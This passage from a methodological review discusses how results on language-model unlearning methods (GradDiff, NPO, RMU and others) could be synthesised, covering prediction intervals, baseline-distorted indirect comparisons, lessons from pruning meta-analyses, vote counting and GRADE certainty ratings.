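The pooled correlation was −0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.06 and an $I^2$ of 55%. The individual correlations ranged from −0.41 to 0.30. The pooled result therefore does not support treating a lower membership score as better.

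Its confidence interval describes only the average. To show the spread of effects in individual settings, Deeks and colleagues recommend a prediction interval:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2},$$

where $t_{k-1}$ comes from a t-distribution. Working backwards from the published figures gives a $\tau$ of about 0.17 on the transformed scale and a prediction interval from roughly −0.60 to 0.39. In a new but similar setting, the membership score could plausibly point either way.

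The five settings still share questions and methods, so Khan and colleagues call the pooled intervals exploratory and treat the separate results as their main evidence. They also repeated the analysis counting each setting as 18 observations, since three seeds of one configuration are not independent, and again leaving out each setting in turn. These checks do not cover variation from training the original and retain-only models, because each setting had only one of each and the extra seeds changed only the unlearning.

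Even careful pooling requires checking what was pooled. In the same audit, the pooled correlation between forget accuracy and $D$ was −0.51 across all the models but +0.47 among the 170 healthy ones. The average was negative because it mixed healthy models with collapsed ones, and a different mix of learning rates would have produced a different average.

### Indirect comparisons through a shared baseline

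Most pairs of unlearning methods have never appeared in the same experiment. Network meta-analysis is meant for this situation. If one study compares A with B and another compares C with B, the difference between A and C can be estimated indirectly:

$$d_{AC} = d_{AB} - d_{CB}.$$

When two studies test different unlearning methods against a common baseline, reviewers can compare the methods indirectly. The baseline cancels out, provided that it is the same treatment in both studies. With enough studies, reviewers can link many methods in a network and rank them all.

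Two papers on WMDP biology show how baseline tuning can distort an indirect comparison. Fan and colleagues' SimNPO kept an MMLU accuracy of 48%, compared with 44% for their NPO baseline. Liao and colleagues' TRU kept 46%, compared with 23% for theirs. Comparing the two methods by their gains over NPO therefore puts TRU 19 points ahead of SimNPO, although TRU's actual score was two points lower. This 21-point error equals the difference between the tuned and untuned NPO baselines.

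RMU scored 57% in both papers, so an indirect comparison through RMU gives the correct difference of two points in SimNPO's favour. A reviewer who compared the methods through both RMU and NPO could see that the results disagree and look for the reason. If the papers had shared only NPO, the calculation would not have revealed the problem.

Deeks and colleagues warn that combining studies with different forms of control can mislead. In a medical network meta-analysis, a 10-milligram dose of a drug is the same treatment in two trials, but "NPO" can be a different treatment in each unlearning paper. Analysts could treat each version of NPO as a separate method, but this would leave few links between papers.

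### The precedent from pruning

Researchers have already tried to pool results in a neighbouring field, neural network pruning. Pruning makes a network smaller by removing some of its weights, which involves a trade-off between size and accuracy much like the one between forgetting and utility in unlearning. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected results from 81 papers to find out which methods worked best. They concluded that they could not determine this from the literature.

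The pruning papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs in 195 combinations, and the most popular combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers didn't compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. In the main plots of the most common combinations, only one paper's results included standard deviations.

Papers also used the same labels for things that differed. Three papers reported that running the AlexNet network takes 371, 724 and 1,500 million operations. Results for a single pruning rule varied almost as much between implementations and training schedules as results did between rules.

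Blalock and colleagues then pruned more than 800 networks to see which of these problems mattered. In one experiment, they trained two copies of the same network with different learning rates and applied two pruning methods to each. The first method never beat the second on the same copy, but it appeared to when its results on one copy were compared with the second method's results on the other. This happened even when they measured only the change in accuracy from the starting point. Subtracting the starting score therefore does not fully correct for different starting models, and a meta-analysis would have to rely on that correction for many unlearning papers.

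The pruning literature did support some broad conclusions. Many papers confirmed that pruning can shrink networks considerably with little loss of accuracy, and that many methods beat random pruning when much of the network is removed. The experiments were too inconsistent to establish small differences between competing methods, but they were enough to establish large effects that appeared repeatedly.

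Blalock and colleagues also released a shared framework for testing pruning methods. Three years later, in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) still found the field confusing and reported that several papers had used severely sub-optimal settings. Unlearning is in a better position because so many papers use the TOFU, MUSE or WMDP benchmarks. But papers that share a dataset may tune their methods differently, and researchers still disagree about the metrics.

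A meta-analysis would also need a complete list of studies. Blalock and colleagues followed the comparisons between pruning papers until, barring oversights, their collection included every pruning paper that had been used as a comparison in it. Unlearning has no equivalent list yet. Xu and colleagues' survey, from September 2026, is a structured narrative review that names the databases and groups of search terms, but the complete queries, dated search results and screening counts are unavailable. Other researchers therefore cannot reconstruct the searches or tell how many papers were excluded, and Xu and colleagues do not claim to have found every study.

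### Synthesis without a pooled number

Reviewers who decide against pooling can still compare studies systematically. McKenzie and Brennan accept several simpler methods, such as reporting the median and range of the effects when variances are missing. They also accept counting how many studies favour each treatment, as long as reviewers classify every study by the direction of its effect, regardless of statistical significance. Counting only significant results treats a small, inconclusive study as evidence that a treatment doesn't work.

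Pooling results by counting wins and losses would fail badly for papers that introduce methods. In McGreivy and Hakim's review of machine learning for fluid equations, 76 articles reported a win over the standard method and four reported a loss. If wins and losses were equally likely, the probability of a split that lopsided would be below one in $10^{17}$. Yet the standard method won most of the comparisons that the reviewers reran with stronger baselines. The count mostly reflected what researchers choose to compare and publish.

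Comparisons between two older methods are more informative, because neither is the team's new proposal. McKenzie and Brennan recommend a structured table when there are serious concerns about bias. For GradDiff and NPO, it could start like this:

| Source and test | Outcome | GradDiff | NPO | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chew and colleagues, LLaVA | Rank among nine methods | 1 | 9 | GradDiff |
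| Chew and colleagues, Qwen | Rank among nine methods | 2 | 9 | GradDiff |
| Dorna and colleagues, TOFU | Overall score without privacy | 0.87 | 0.69 | GradDiff |
| Dorna and colleagues, TOFU | Overall score with privacy | 0.01 | 0.15 | NPO |
| Peleg and colleagues, Challenger disaster | Facts still known, direct or indirect questions | 12% | 28% | GradDiff |
| Peleg and colleagues, nearby topics | Accuracy on new questions | 13.6% | 20.8% | NPO |
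| Reisizadeh and colleagues, TOFU | Leakage in 128 samples (retain-only model: 0.622) | 0.835 | 0.745 | NPO |

A count of four to three would mean little, since several rows come from the same study. A more useful finding is that GradDiff tends to do better when the score rewards removing answers, and NPO when privacy or nearby knowledge counts. The leakage result doesn't fit this pattern, because GradDiff's model leaked more than NPO's. NPO's last-place results in GEMMU may also be due to its missing retain term.

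McKenzie and Brennan caution that dropping the meta-analysis does not remove the underlying problems, because biased studies and unpublished results also distort a table or a count of results. If two studies are too different to average, a reviewer should also hesitate before counting them as votes on the same question.

### Rating certainty

Cochrane asks reviewers to consider the certainty of the evidence when they interpret a synthesis, whether or not they pooled the results. They usually do this with GRADE, which rates the certainty for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (from a setting unlike the reader's), imprecision, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished.

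An unlearning review could use the same scale, and comparisons on copies of one model could also start at high certainty. The claim that GradDiff is better than NPO would then drop one level for inconsistency, another for imprecision, and probably a third for the risk of unequal tuning, which would leave it at very low certainty.

The claim that RMU lowers Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology to 31% or 32% would get a much higher certainty rating. Li et al., Fan et al. and Liao et al. all reported scores in that range. They may have tested the same released model, in which case their agreement is stronger evidence that the scoring is reproducible than that the method is. Moderate certainty therefore seems reasonable. The rating would cover only accuracy on those questions, not whether RMU removed the knowledge.

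Each reduction has a stated reason, so readers can disagree with one without discarding the whole assessment. A pooled average can't show the separate reasons its evidence was inconsistent and imprecise.

### Running one protocol on all the models

Unlearning researchers can also test all the released checkpoints with the same outcome measures and scoring code, rather than rely only on published numbers. Song and colleagues did this for the 398 unlearned models released with OpenUnlearning.

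A reviewer can use released checkpoints to calculate how much a score might change with different test questions. But if every checkpoint descends from the same trained model, the reviewer can't calculate how much the score would change with a different training seed. The original teams also chose the settings and which models to release, and retesting those models can't remove any bias these choices introduced.

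Training new models solves more of the problem and takes little time when the models are small. A team comparing eight methods on TOFU with ten training seeds would train ten original and ten retain-only models, which would take a little over three hours at ten minutes per model. The 80 unlearning runs would take 20 hours at the 15 minutes each that Dorna and colleagues report, and a search as large as theirs would add about 50 hours. The training and unlearning times may come from different hardware, but the total is roughly 73 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 280 hours of skilled work to grade 300 papers for risk of bias.

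Such an experiment would use the same estimand for each method, with a valid variance estimate and a baseline tuned in the same way. It would cover only invented authors and a model with one billion parameters. Other teams could repeat the protocol on larger models and real data with their own training runs, and those results could be pooled in a random-effects meta-analysis.
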